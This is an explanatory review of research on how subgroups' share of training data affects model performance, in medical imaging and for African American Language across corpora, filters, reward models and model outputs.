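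When σ² is zero, the group's share makes no difference, because other people's examples are just as useful. When τ² is zero, only the group's own examples help. Most real cases fall between the two, so the same experiment can produce a strong effect for one disease and almost none for another.

Under the formula, if the total is fixed, a group's error can't rise when the group gets more examples, but it did for the women's left kidneys in AMOS. Rolf and colleagues also found an exception to the second term. Of their 16,965 training images of skin lesions, 7,401 came from one study that contained only harmless lesions. Removing that study raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

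### The best share for a small group

Suppose a developer can collect a fixed number of examples and wants the lowest average error across the whole population. Because the total is fixed, the second and third terms stay the same however the developer divides the examples, so the division affects the average error only through the first term.

Each example moved from the majority to the minority lowers the minority's error and raises the majority's. The effect on the population average depends on how many people are in each group, so the developer multiplies each change by the group's share of the population, γ. It makes sense to keep moving examples until one more would be worth the same in either group. An extra example lowers a group's first term by roughly p·σ²/n_g^(p+1), so the balance comes when γσ²/n_g^(p+1) is equal for all groups. Rearranging gives

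best share of the data ∝ (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)).

If a minority makes up 10% of the population and has the same σ² as the majority, its best share of the data depends on p. When p = 1, the exponent is 1/2, so each group's best share is proportional to the square root of its population share. The square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.316 and 0.949, so the minority's best share is 0.316/(0.316 + 0.949), or 25%. When p = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3 and the minority's best share is about 19%.

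The next table shows the first term of the error at three shares, for p = 1. The values are in units of σ²/n, which is what the first term equals for a group that supplied the whole dataset.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority's error | Majority's error | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Raising the minority's share of the data from 10% to 25% cuts this part of its error by 60% and raises the majority's by only 20%, because the majority has so many examples that losing some has little effect. Under these assumptions, even a developer who cares only about the average error should over-represent the minority. A developer who wants equal errors would choose 50%, but the average would then be no better than with proportional data.

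The best share also rises if the minority's examples are harder to learn from. At p = 1, the best share is 40% if the minority's σ² is four times the majority's, and 50% if it is nine times.

### What the fitted values showed

Rolf and colleagues estimated the constants for five datasets: small pictures of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, records from online courses, and census data on income. p ranged from 0.018, for women in the census data, to 0.54, for vehicles. Doubling a group's examples removes 31% of the first term when p is 0.54, but only about 1% when p is 0.018. A low p also brings the best share closer to the group's share of the population. With p = 0.2, the 10% minority should get only 14% of the data.

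The groups differed in how much they gained from each other's images. In the picture task, classifying things as travelling by air or by land, nearly all the improvement on animals came from pictures of animals, according to the fitted formula, and nearly all the improvement on vehicles came from pictures of vehicles. In the skin-lesion data, images of people aged 55 or over improved the model's performance on younger patients, but images of younger patients barely improved its performance on older ones. The fitted value of p also differed between groups, although the best-share formula assumes a single value.

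These estimates are fragile because quite different combinations of constants can fit the same results about equally well. Rolf and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simulated pilot study. They drew 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted the formula, and calculated which mixture of the two in a new, larger training set would give the lowest error for whichever genre had the higher error. Across ten runs, each with fresh draws, the recommended share for one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

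On average, the recommended mixtures still gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than proportional or equal shares did, without raising the overall error. But a developer would run only one pilot and could easily get one of the extreme estimates. The researchers advise treating such an estimate as one signal among many.

Their more dependable finding doesn't rely on the formula. In the picture task, overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. In the skin-lesion task, it rose when older patients' share fell below 20%. Between these extremes, overall error was nearly flat, but the errors for the separate groups still changed considerably.

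### When the share matters

A formula with constants that differ for every group doesn't explain why one group needs its own examples and another doesn't. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for the reason by splitting four datasets (coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments) in many ways. For each split, they took a model already trained on a random sample of the data and fine-tuned it on eleven sets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

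They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the data. In the three real-world datasets, slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as the group's share goes from 0% to 100%. The table gives some results from fine-tuning the whole model.

| Task | How the researchers split the data | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|
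| Fluid around the lungs on X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 |
| | Women or men | 0.004 |
| | White or non-White patients | −0.003 |
| Malignant skin lesions | Source of the images | 0.129 |
| | Women or men | 0.058 |
| Toxic online comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 0.094 |
| | Mentions race or not | 0.037 |

Random splits, which should have no effect, gave slopes between −0.010 and 0.008. The figures for sex and race in the X-ray data are therefore indistinguishable from zero, but the share of each sex clearly mattered for skin lesions. The comment groups are based on what a comment mentions, not who wrote it. The results therefore show that a model needs examples of comments about gay people to judge such comments well, but they don't test whether it needs comments written by gay people.

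Three common explanations each matched some of the results, but none predicted the slopes in every dataset. The first is that a group benefits from more data if it was rare in the model's earlier training. Patients with support devices, such as tubes, were rare in the X-ray data, yet the model did no better on them when their share rose. The second is that a group benefits if the model starts out doing badly on it, and the third is that unequal disease rates are responsible for the slopes.

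Alloula and colleagues instead propose the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before giving an answer. If images of women and men with fluid around the lungs produce nearly the same lists, what the model learns from men also works for women. But the model needs examples of both frontal and side views if the two views produce very different lists.

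In one example, the researchers coloured digits red or green and trained a model to classify each as odd or even. The model's representations didn't separate the digits by colour, and changing the share of red digits barely affected accuracy on them. The representations did separate low digits from high ones, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply as that group's share of the data approached zero.

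### What the proof guarantees

The researchers measure separation with the total variation distance, ε, which is the largest difference between two groups in the probability of any set of representations. It ranges from 0, where the groups are indistinguishable, to 1, where they don't overlap. The researchers calculate it separately for images with and without the disease, so that a higher disease rate in one group doesn't count as separation.

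They prove a limit for two models that have the same internal representation and differ only in the final step, which turns the representation into an answer:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

If the groups' representations differ by at most ε, then the accuracy of any rule for turning representations into answers can differ by at most ε between one group and everyone. This holds for both the model trained with a small share of the group and the model trained with a large share, so the group's accuracy can differ between the two models by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.03 and a change of 0.01 in overall accuracy, changing the group's share could alter its accuracy by at most 7 percentage points.

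The guarantee rules out a large effect only when separation is low; otherwise the effect may be large or small. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. In the skin-lesion data, it was above 50 percentage points for every split, even random ones, because estimates of ε tend to be high when there are few images.

The evidence that more separation goes with a larger effect is therefore experimental. Separation correlated with the loss slopes in all three real-world datasets. When the researchers fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93.

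They also tried to show that separation is a cause. While training an X-ray model, they added a penalty that pulled the representations of frontal and side views together. The average accuracy slope across five ways of splitting the patients fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and a model may respond less to its training data simply because it has learned less about disease. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is much weaker than the correlations.

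Many medical models may compute features that differ between demographic groups. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million slides of human tissue. They could predict a patient's sex with an average AUC of 0.83, and self-reported race with 0.66, from the features that a general pathology model computed. Balancing the groups in training lowered these figures by less than 0.02. Such predictions don't show that a diagnostic model uses the same information, so a developer can't use them to determine whether a group's share of the training data will affect the model's diagnoses.

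### Balancing views or balancing patients

Alloula and colleagues measured how strongly different attributes separated the images in two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each already trained on over a million images. They used these measurements to predict where balancing the data would matter. X-ray view and scanner type separated the images most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanner type raised the groups' average accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing it by sex or race did little to improve accuracy.

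A hospital with money to label 1,000 more X-rays might therefore do better to add side views than more images of women. Choosing images by how they were taken could still help a demographic group indirectly. In the chest X-ray data, 35% of scans from portable machines showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 11% from fixed machines. If one group has portable scans more often, a better balance of scanner types should also improve the model's results for that group.

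The evidence for this finding is narrow. All the tasks had yes-or-no answers, so the finding may not apply to chatbots, which write whole paragraphs. The groups were also broad, and a result for White and non-White patients can't show that the share of each ethnic group is unimportant. Most of the models had already learned from every group before fine-tuning, so a group with a 0% share was missing only from the last stage of training. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the effects on loss were about ten times as large as when they retrained only the final layer.

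Another limit is that separation indicates only whether a group's share of the data is likely to matter, not which share is best. Alloula and colleagues suggest that it could help developers choose the mix of languages for a large language model, but they haven't tested this. They also warn that people could misuse their results to justify not collecting data from marginalised groups.

### When better data is hard to get

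Sometimes a group clearly needs more examples, but few exist. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) gives rates of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, of 1.0 per 100,000 among Black people and 23.5 per 100,000 among White people. Collecting enough images of melanoma on dark skin could therefore take many years. The need is serious because 73% of Black patients survive the disease for ten years, compared with 88% of White patients. The paper also cites research by Groh and others in which neural networks did best on skin tones similar to those they had trained on.

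Adding data from elsewhere is quicker but unreliable. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on the records of 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. A rise in an ethnic group's share of the records was not significantly related to the models' accuracy for that group. At one hospital, adding records from any other hospital improved accuracy for White and Black patients but nearly always lowered it for patients in the "Other" category.

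This test didn't isolate the effect of the group's share, because the new records also doubled the dataset and came from a different hospital. Most hospitals face this situation, though. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy was lower where the rate of positive predictions for a group differed more from its true rate of positive cases. If the added hospital has much sicker patients, for example, a model may learn to predict too many bad outcomes.

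The best results came from combining added data with calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities after training. When a calibrated model assigns patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them should have the outcome.

### Reweighting and worst-group training

A developer who can't collect more data can still change how much each existing example counts in training. In the standard form of reweighting, each example's weight is its group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. Suppose a group is 10% of the population but supplies only 100 of 10,000 images, or 1%. Each of its images gets a weight of 10, and everyone else's get about 0.91. The group then has as much influence on training as if it had supplied 1,000 images.

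But the group still has only 100 patients. If none of them has a certain form of the disease, weighting cannot add an example of it. With the added weight, a wrong label counts ten times as much, and a different 100 patients could have produced a noticeably different model. Oversampling, which repeats the group's examples, has the same drawback. Tan and colleagues note that repetition adds no new information and makes a model prone to overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of its few examples instead of a general pattern.

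*Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) reports that within a single skin type, accuracy tended to be lower for the tones with fewer training images. It proposes weighting images by individual skin tone rather than by broad category. Researchers have also used reweighting on image generators to change who appears in the pictures.

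Worst-group training (technically, group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the highest average loss of any group, rather than the average loss over all examples. This prevents a model from offsetting poor results for a small group with good results for a large one. In practice, training puts more weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

Rolf and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training across a range of group shares. On the picture and skin-lesion data, worst-group training reduced the groups' errors more than reweighting did. It sometimes reduced the overall error too, for instance when older patients supplied less than 20% of the skin-lesion images. Reweighting had little effect on the course and census data, and it increased the error on book reviews.

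Both methods helped most when one group had almost no examples. They helped less once the training set had a good mixture of groups, and neither improved results as much as starting with a good mixture did. Much of their value therefore seems to come from making up for a poor mixture. Worst-group training is also based on the assumption that the group with the highest loss will benefit from more attention. But Alloula and colleagues found groups on which the model did badly at first and hardly improved when their share of the data rose.

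Even so, Weng and colleagues cite a comparison of remedies for bias in chest X-ray models in which simple balancing was among the most successful.

### Gaps that come from the threshold

Some gaps arise after training, when a hospital turns a model's scores into decisions. For example, a hospital might treat any X-ray that scores above 0.5 for pneumonia as positive. A model could rank sick patients above healthy ones equally well in two groups, but give slightly higher scores to everyone in one group. The AUC, which measures ranking, would be the same for both groups, but the group with higher scores would get more false alarms and fewer missed cases.

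Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern among 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals. No model's AUC differed significantly between race groups within either hospital, but at one hospital, 107 of the models had a significant difference in false alarms. For a typical model, the race group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 X-rays without the disease or other finding than the group with the fewest.

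Among patients under 40 at that hospital, the models typically raised false alarms on 28 of every 100 clear X-rays from White patients and 13 of every 100 from Hispanic patients, so judged on false alarms alone, they would seem to serve Hispanic patients better. But they detected only 50 of every 100 real findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70 of every 100 in White patients.

The researchers also trained some models on a racially balanced set of X-rays. The typical gap in false alarms was 9.6 per 100, compared with 8.9 for models trained on the natural mixture. This is weak evidence against balancing, because the balanced set had only about 28,000 images, compared with 180,300 in the natural one, and the researchers balanced only the first stage of training, in which the models learned to represent X-rays. They then used unbalanced images to teach the models to recognise disease.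 The results also don't prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. At the hospital with the larger gaps, the typical difference in AUC was 0.060, but the test could usually detect only differences of about 0.082 or more.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals check the threshold for each group before they retrain a model, though they didn't test separate thresholds themselves. A lower threshold for Hispanic patients would catch more of their illnesses but cause more false alarms, so someone has to decide how many unnecessary follow-up tests are worth one earlier diagnosis.

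## African American Language, from training corpus to model output

African American Language (AAL) has its own grammar. "He be driving" means he drives regularly, "he at home" needs no "is", and "ain't nobody" uses two negatives where Standard American English (SAE) allows one. More than 30 million people speak AAL, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026).

Researchers have measured how AAL fares at each stage of building a language model, from the text developers collect to the answers users read. Most of them examined existing corpora and models. X-ray researchers can retrain a model on data with a different share of women, but few researchers have tried anything similar with AAL, so the evidence about causes is weaker.

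### How much AAL the corpora contain

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 public training corpora for AAL with a classifier that Blodgett and others built in 2016. According to *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), the classifier's makers matched tweets with known locations to census figures on race in each neighbourhood. The classifier learned which words were more common where more residents were Black. Given a new text, it estimates how closely the language matches that of each of four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and other. *Data Caricatures* counted a document as AAL if "African American" had the highest estimate.

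| Corpus | Documents flagged as AAL | Share of all documents |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool | (estimated from a sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma, used for the first Olmo models | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| C4 | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| Olmo-mix, used for Olmo 2 | (estimated from a sample) | 0.02% |
| RedPajama | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu, educational pages only | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

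The two versions of C4 differ only in whether the developers removed pages containing any word on a list of banned terms. This filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those flagged as AAL. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common AAL feature before filtering but much less prominent afterward.

Deas and colleagues call AAL underrepresented because it makes up a far smaller share of each corpus than its speakers do of the US population. Thirty million speakers would be about 9% of Americans, which is about fifty times the highest share in the table. But population share is a poor target for a corpus of written text. Many AAL speakers write their emails and reports in SAE, and much everyday AAL is spoken and never reaches the web. The corpora also include English from Britain, India and Nigeria. A perfect sample of the world's written English would therefore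 contain much less than 9% AAL, though nobody knows how much less.

Another question is whether a corpus has enough AAL for a model to learn it. Whether Dolma's 3.1 million flagged documents are enough depends on what is in them.

### What the flagged documents contain

Three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had flagged in C4. They found AAL features in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier had assigned a 50% to 60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23% of those with a probability of at least 90%. Many of the wrongly flagged texts were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier had apparently learned the topics of tweets from Black neighbourhoods as well as their sentence structure.

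The true share of AAL may therefore be less than half the flagged share. But the classifier probably misses some AAL. For example, a long news article that quotes an AAL speaker for two paragraphs would count as SAE. The annotators read only flagged texts, so they couldn't estimate how often this happens.

Texts with real AAL features often came from somebody imitating the dialect. The annotators thought that 51% of such texts in C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and most of those didn't look human-written. Some came from companies' social media accounts, including one that told readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. These judgements are fallible, since annotators in an earlier study judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not human. Even so, a large part of what a model could learn about AAL from C4 seems to misrepresent it.

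Song lyrics are another large source. About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 share a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, and the real figure is probably higher because no collection of lyrics is complete. Lyrics are authentic AAL, but people don't usually write that way when they ask a chatbot for everyday help, such as with a tax form.

The three annotators also judged 28.9% of the C4 texts inappropriate for a model to write, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These percentages reflect the annotators' individual opinions more than the corpus, because they hardly agreed with each other on either question, and their agreement on stereotypes was slightly worse than chance.

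### Do quality filters remove AAL?

Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of AAL and SAE documents from RedPajama-v2. The filters score a text's language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the AAL documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia's formal style has little in common with AAL.

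This result is less clear than it looks. To get strong examples of AAL, the researchers used only documents with a classifier probability of at least 80%, but in C4 the native speakers had found AAL in fewer than a third of such texts. Some filters may have been rejecting lists of rappers' names, which any developer would want to remove, rather than AAL.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using material known to be AAL: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. Most filters therefore favor everyday AAL speech, which is the kind most needed for training, but the web has very few transcripts of it. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may affect AAL's share of the training data more than filtering does.

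### Splitting and predicting the words

Yang measured how much more finely tokenisers split AAL by comparing tweets in AAL with versions that people had rewritten in SAE. Across seven tokenisers, AAL needed about seven more tokens per 100 words, so a user who pays by the token would pay slightly more. In texts that software had converted into other dialects, Appalachian and Chicano English also took more tokens than SAE, but Indian and Singaporean English took fewer.

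Yang's character-by-character test left the accuracy gap in place, but it can't rule out that tokenisation contributes to the gap. The nine models were trained on ordinary tokens and given single characters only during the test. If awkward splitting makes AAL harder to learn in the first place, the damage would already be in the models' weights, and changing the tokeniser afterwards wouldn't undo it. Testing this would require training a model with a different tokeniser.

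Yang also measured how well nine untuned base models predicted the AAL and SAE versions of each reasoning problem. Loss was higher for AAL in every model, by an average of 0.56 per token. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the models typically gave the next AAL token e^(−0.56), or 57%, of the probability they gave the next SAE token.

A small share of AAL in the training data would produce this pattern, but so could the models' familiarity with the SAE wording. The SAE problems came from public benchmarks, such as a well-known set of school mathematics questions, which the models may have seen in training. AAL speakers rewrote the problems later for a benchmark called ReDial, and any new wording might be harder to predict than a familiar one. Testing the models on a third version, newly reworded in SAE, would show how much of the gap is due to dialect.

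### Comparing what two texts would teach

Yang then asked what a model would learn from each version. During training, every document produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model's internal numbers that would make that document easier to predict. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two gradients match. It is 1 if they make the same adjustments in the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common.

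What a model would learn from the AAL and SAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of only 0.35, lower than the 0.57 average for two unrelated problems in SAE. Yang compared this with the effect of deliberately damaging the SAE text.

| What Yang compared with an SAE problem | Average similarity of the gradients |
|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters swapped for random ones | 0.50 |
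| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAL | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Yang's measurements don't establish the paper's conclusion that AAL is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text. A gradient for next-token prediction depends on the exact words, and the unrelated SAE problems shared a dialect and often a format. The low gradient similarity between AAL and SAE text shows that wording influences the gradient more than meaning does. It could even mean that models can learn more from AAL text, because they haven't already learned the same material from SAE.

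That reading fits Alloula and colleagues' latent separation hypothesis, which predicts that a group's share of the training data can matter when a model represents that group differently from others. Yang found that a simple classifier could identify a problem's dialect from a model's internal representation with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models tested. When models separate the dialects this clearly, training on SAE may do little to improve performance on AAL, and adding AAL data could help considerably, though high separation doesn't guarantee it.

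### Reward models

Reward models, whose scores steer a chatbot's later training, can also treat the two dialects differently. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to convert the questions and answers into AAL, applying ten grammar rules and ten rules for spelling that reflects pronunciation. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAL. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

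In one example, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored a refusal higher than the answer "1234" when the text was in SAE, but scored "1234" higher when the text was in AAL ("What my partner iPhone PIN?").

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of each answer in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the SAE version higher, even when the question was in AAL. Training with these scores would push a chatbot to answer AAL speakers in SAE.

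The size of this effect is doubtful because the converted text is often strange, with spellings such as "rememba", "divusity" and "uploat". AAL speakers had rated text from the same software only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model may give "divusity" a lower score because it looks like a typing error. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 texts that people had written in AAL, paired with SAE versions also written by people. Only six models scored the SAE versions higher, while nine scored the AAL texts higher and two showed no significant difference. This test has a weakness too, because most of the texts were tweets and the reward models had to score them without an accompanying question.

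Yang also found mixed results after giving ten reward models the ReDial problems in both dialects, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but which dialect scored higher depended on the subject. Across the models, scores were higher with SAE for programming problems and with AAL for logic and planning, and all the differences were small.

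Both studies found that reward models can respond to dialect even when the meaning hasn't changed. Their results differ on whether AAL always scores lower than SAE, partly because Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answers, while Yang changed only that of the question. The uniform penalty also appeared only with AAL generated by software. Reward models may well steer chatbots towards SAE, but these studies don't establish that the models give lower scores to everything an AAL speaker writes.

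In a separate test, Yang had reward models score one-word answers to "What is the greatest thing ever?" The models scored words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", higher than words found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate". Such single-word results are hard to interpret because the words differ in much more than dialect, and "Calculate" is an odd answer to the question in any variety of English.

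Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of AAL in preference data partly explains the lower accuracy. They ran the 2016 classifier on the public datasets behind 13 of the reward models. Its average AAL estimate was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for AAL written by people. This shows that AAL is rare in the data, but the researchers didn't train a reward model with more of it.

### Reasoning and rewriting

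The next table shows how much worse some finished models did when Yang gave them reasoning problems in AAL. The models reasoned step by step, and the figures are averages across programming, logic, mathematics and planning.

| Model | Errors in SAE | Errors in AAL | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 35% |
| Qwen 27B | 7.7% | 12.1% | 57% |
| Llama 70B | 26.3% | 30.7% | 17% |
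| Llama 8B | 44.1% | 49.8% | 13% |
| Gemma 27B | 33.3% | 34.9% | 5% |

The gap between SAE and AAL ranges from 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points, and the two best models fall in the middle, at 3.1 for GPT-5.5 and 4.4 for Qwen 27B. Because these two models make so few mistakes in SAE, a gap of a few points is a larger relative increase in errors. An AAL speaker who uses GPT-5.5 still gets far better answers than an SAE speaker who uses Llama 8B, but gets about a third more wrong answers than an SAE speaker who uses GPT-5.5.

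Models also tend to change the dialect when they continue a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models on 17,479 tweets in AAL, each with an SAE translation. The researchers split each tweet into an opening and a continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole set, the SAE continuation was more predictable for every model, even after an AAL opening. The preference was strongest for double negatives and similar constructions.

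Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the SAE translations, while the AAL came from real tweets. Machine-written text may be easier for language models to predict whatever its dialect, so this test probably overstates the preference for SAE. When the researchers showed the models both continuations and asked which was better, the results varied more. After an AAL opening, Phi-4 chose SAE 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose AAL 63.4% of the time.

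The dialect also affected whether models labelled a tweet's mood as positive, negative or neutral. When a model gave two AAL versions of a tweet the same label, it still gave the SAE version a different one in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. A company that uses such a model to sort customer complaints could misjudge some customers' mood because of their grammar.

### Judging the speaker

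A model can understand AAL and still produce prejudiced judgements about the people who use it. Hofmann and others showed this in 2024 by adapting a sociolinguistic technique in which listeners rate the character of speakers of different dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) summarises their experiment. Hofmann's team gave models sentences of the form "A person who says [tweet] is ..." and compared the probabilities of different adjectives. Tweets in AAL made words such as "dirty" and "lazy" more likely than tweets in SAE did, although the prompts didn't mention race. The prejudice extended to predictions about employment and crime. Using larger models or training them on human feedback didn't remove it.

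Kondapally and colleagues used 2,019 AAL tweets, each paired with an SAE version by a crowd worker. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024, to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation. They measured the gap between the two versions' ratings with Cohen's d, the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

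When the models rated tweets separately, they rated SAE more favorably on nearly every trait, though many of the gaps were small. The gap for articulation was between 0.59 and 0.69. When the researchers put both versions in the same prompt, the gaps generally grew, and DeepSeek-V3's were 52% larger on average. An employer might ask a model to rank several job applicants at once, so a test that shows the model one applicant at a time could miss much of the problem. However, some other Llama models had smaller gaps in the side-by-side test than Llama 3.1 8B did.

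Naming the dialects widened the side-by-side gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. These results give little support to what developers often assume, that safety training at least deals with explicit references to a group.

However, a crowd worker's careful rewrite is likely to be tidier than a spontaneous tweet, so tidiness, as well as SAE, may have improved the models' output in this comparison. Casual tweets by SAE speakers would have been a useful control.

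Kondapally and colleagues describe work by Bui and others, who gave models texts with the same meaning in Standard German and in regional dialects. The models attached more negative qualities to some of the dialects than to Standard German. American ideas about race can't fully explain that result, which suggests that models also learn a broader prejudice against non-standard speech. In AAL's case, racial prejudice and this broader prejudice probably reinforce each other.

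### Training a model to treat paired texts alike

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the gap by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,600 of the tweet pairs. For each pair, they trained the model to give the AAL tweet the same scores it had given the SAE tweet on its own. The technique is called counterfactual fairness fine-tuning because the target scores are those the model would have given if the dialect alone had been different.

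It narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others. When tweets were rated separately, the gap narrowed for half the traits, although the paper gives conflicting lists of which ones improved. When tweets were rated side by side, it narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the instruction.

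The mixed outcome isn't surprising, because the training examples never showed two tweets together, so the model wasn't trained on the comparison that produced the largest gaps. The method also treats the SAE scores as correct, so if the model misjudges how rude a tweet is in SAE, it learns to make the same mistake in AAL.

### Would more AAL in the corpus help?

Each stage shows some disadvantage for AAL, but these measurements cannot show how much of it comes from AAL's small share of the corpus. The most direct test would be to train models from scratch on corpora of equal size that differ only in that share, for example 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The added AAL should replace SAE on similar subjects and in a similar tone, or effects of topic could be mistaken for effects of dialect. Each share would need several training runs, and every model would need the same tuning afterward.

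Researchers could train another set of models on the same amount of lyrics and imitations instead of natural AAL. If those models did worse on problems written by AAL speakers, the source of the text would matter as well as its share of the training data.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for AAL. One obstacle is a shortage of text. The transcribed conversations that Deas and colleagues used contain only about 700,000 words, which is tiny for a training corpus.

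The closest attempt, *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026), used other dialects. It continued the training of three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 national varieties of English, including Nigerian, Indian and Jamaican. It then tested the models on a set of language tasks, both in standard English and in a version that software had converted into AAL.

| Model | Standard English, before and after | AAL, before and after |
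|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4% → 59.1% | 56.1% → 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% → 46.6% | 43.2% → 38.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8% → 50.6% | 52.8% → 42.3% |

The gap between the dialects narrowed in all three models, but only because scores fell further in standard English than in AAL. A performance gap should therefore always be reported with the scores behind it, since it can narrow while results for AAL speakers get worse. The result provides little evidence about the effect of training on AAL itself, because the extra text wasn't AAL and training on a small, unusual collection can make a model lose other skills. Painter and colleagues also cite a more encouraging case, in which continued training on Québec French narrowed the gap for that dialect with limited damage to other results.

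Training on smaller amounts of AAL has had some effect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that light fine-tuning on continuations in the same dialect as their openings made the six models choose AAL after an AAL opening 6 to 12 percentage points more often, and hardly changed their choices after SAE openings. In speech recognition, *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) found that fine-tuning on more AAL recordings cut the relative gap in error rates from 25% to 15.4%.

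A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, however, because models have already learned more AAL than they normally use. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* recorded the six models' internal activity on paired AAL and SAE texts and calculated the average difference. Adding a multiple of that difference to a running model raised how often it chose AAL after an AAL opening by 18 to 24 points, without further training. Three native speakers compared 200 pairs of continuations from the adjusted and original models, without knowing which was which. They judged the adjusted model's dialect a better match in 73% of cases and the original's in about 10%. They also flagged the adjusted text as exaggerated much less often.

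This adjustment, called activation steering, can only bring out patterns the model has already learned, so at least part of the preference for SAE is a default. Adding more AAL to the corpus might still help models understand the dialect, but a company could change what the models write without doing so.

### What AAL speakers want

Whether a company should make that change depends on its users. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans and asked 228 to assess model-written AAL. Participants wanted to choose when a model uses AAL. They tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAL in casual ones. Quality wasn't the main obstacle, since with suitable instructions and examples, the models' AAL seemed about as authentic to participants as transcripts of Black Americans' speech.

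*Finding A Voice* (2025) found that text chatbots using African American Language (AAL) did no better than those using Standard American English, even among AAL speakers. In spoken conversations, though, participants preferred a chatbot with an African American voice. They judged other people's conversations rather than having their own, so their reactions in daily use might differ.

Given these preferences, a reward model that favours an SAE reply to an AAL question may be doing what many AAL speakers want, at least for questions about subjects such as tax forms. But a program that replaces a user's "Imma" with "I'm going to" changes the user's own words, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites interviews in which Black users described such corrections as hurtful. A preference for replies in SAE also doesn't justify more wrong answers to questions in AAL.

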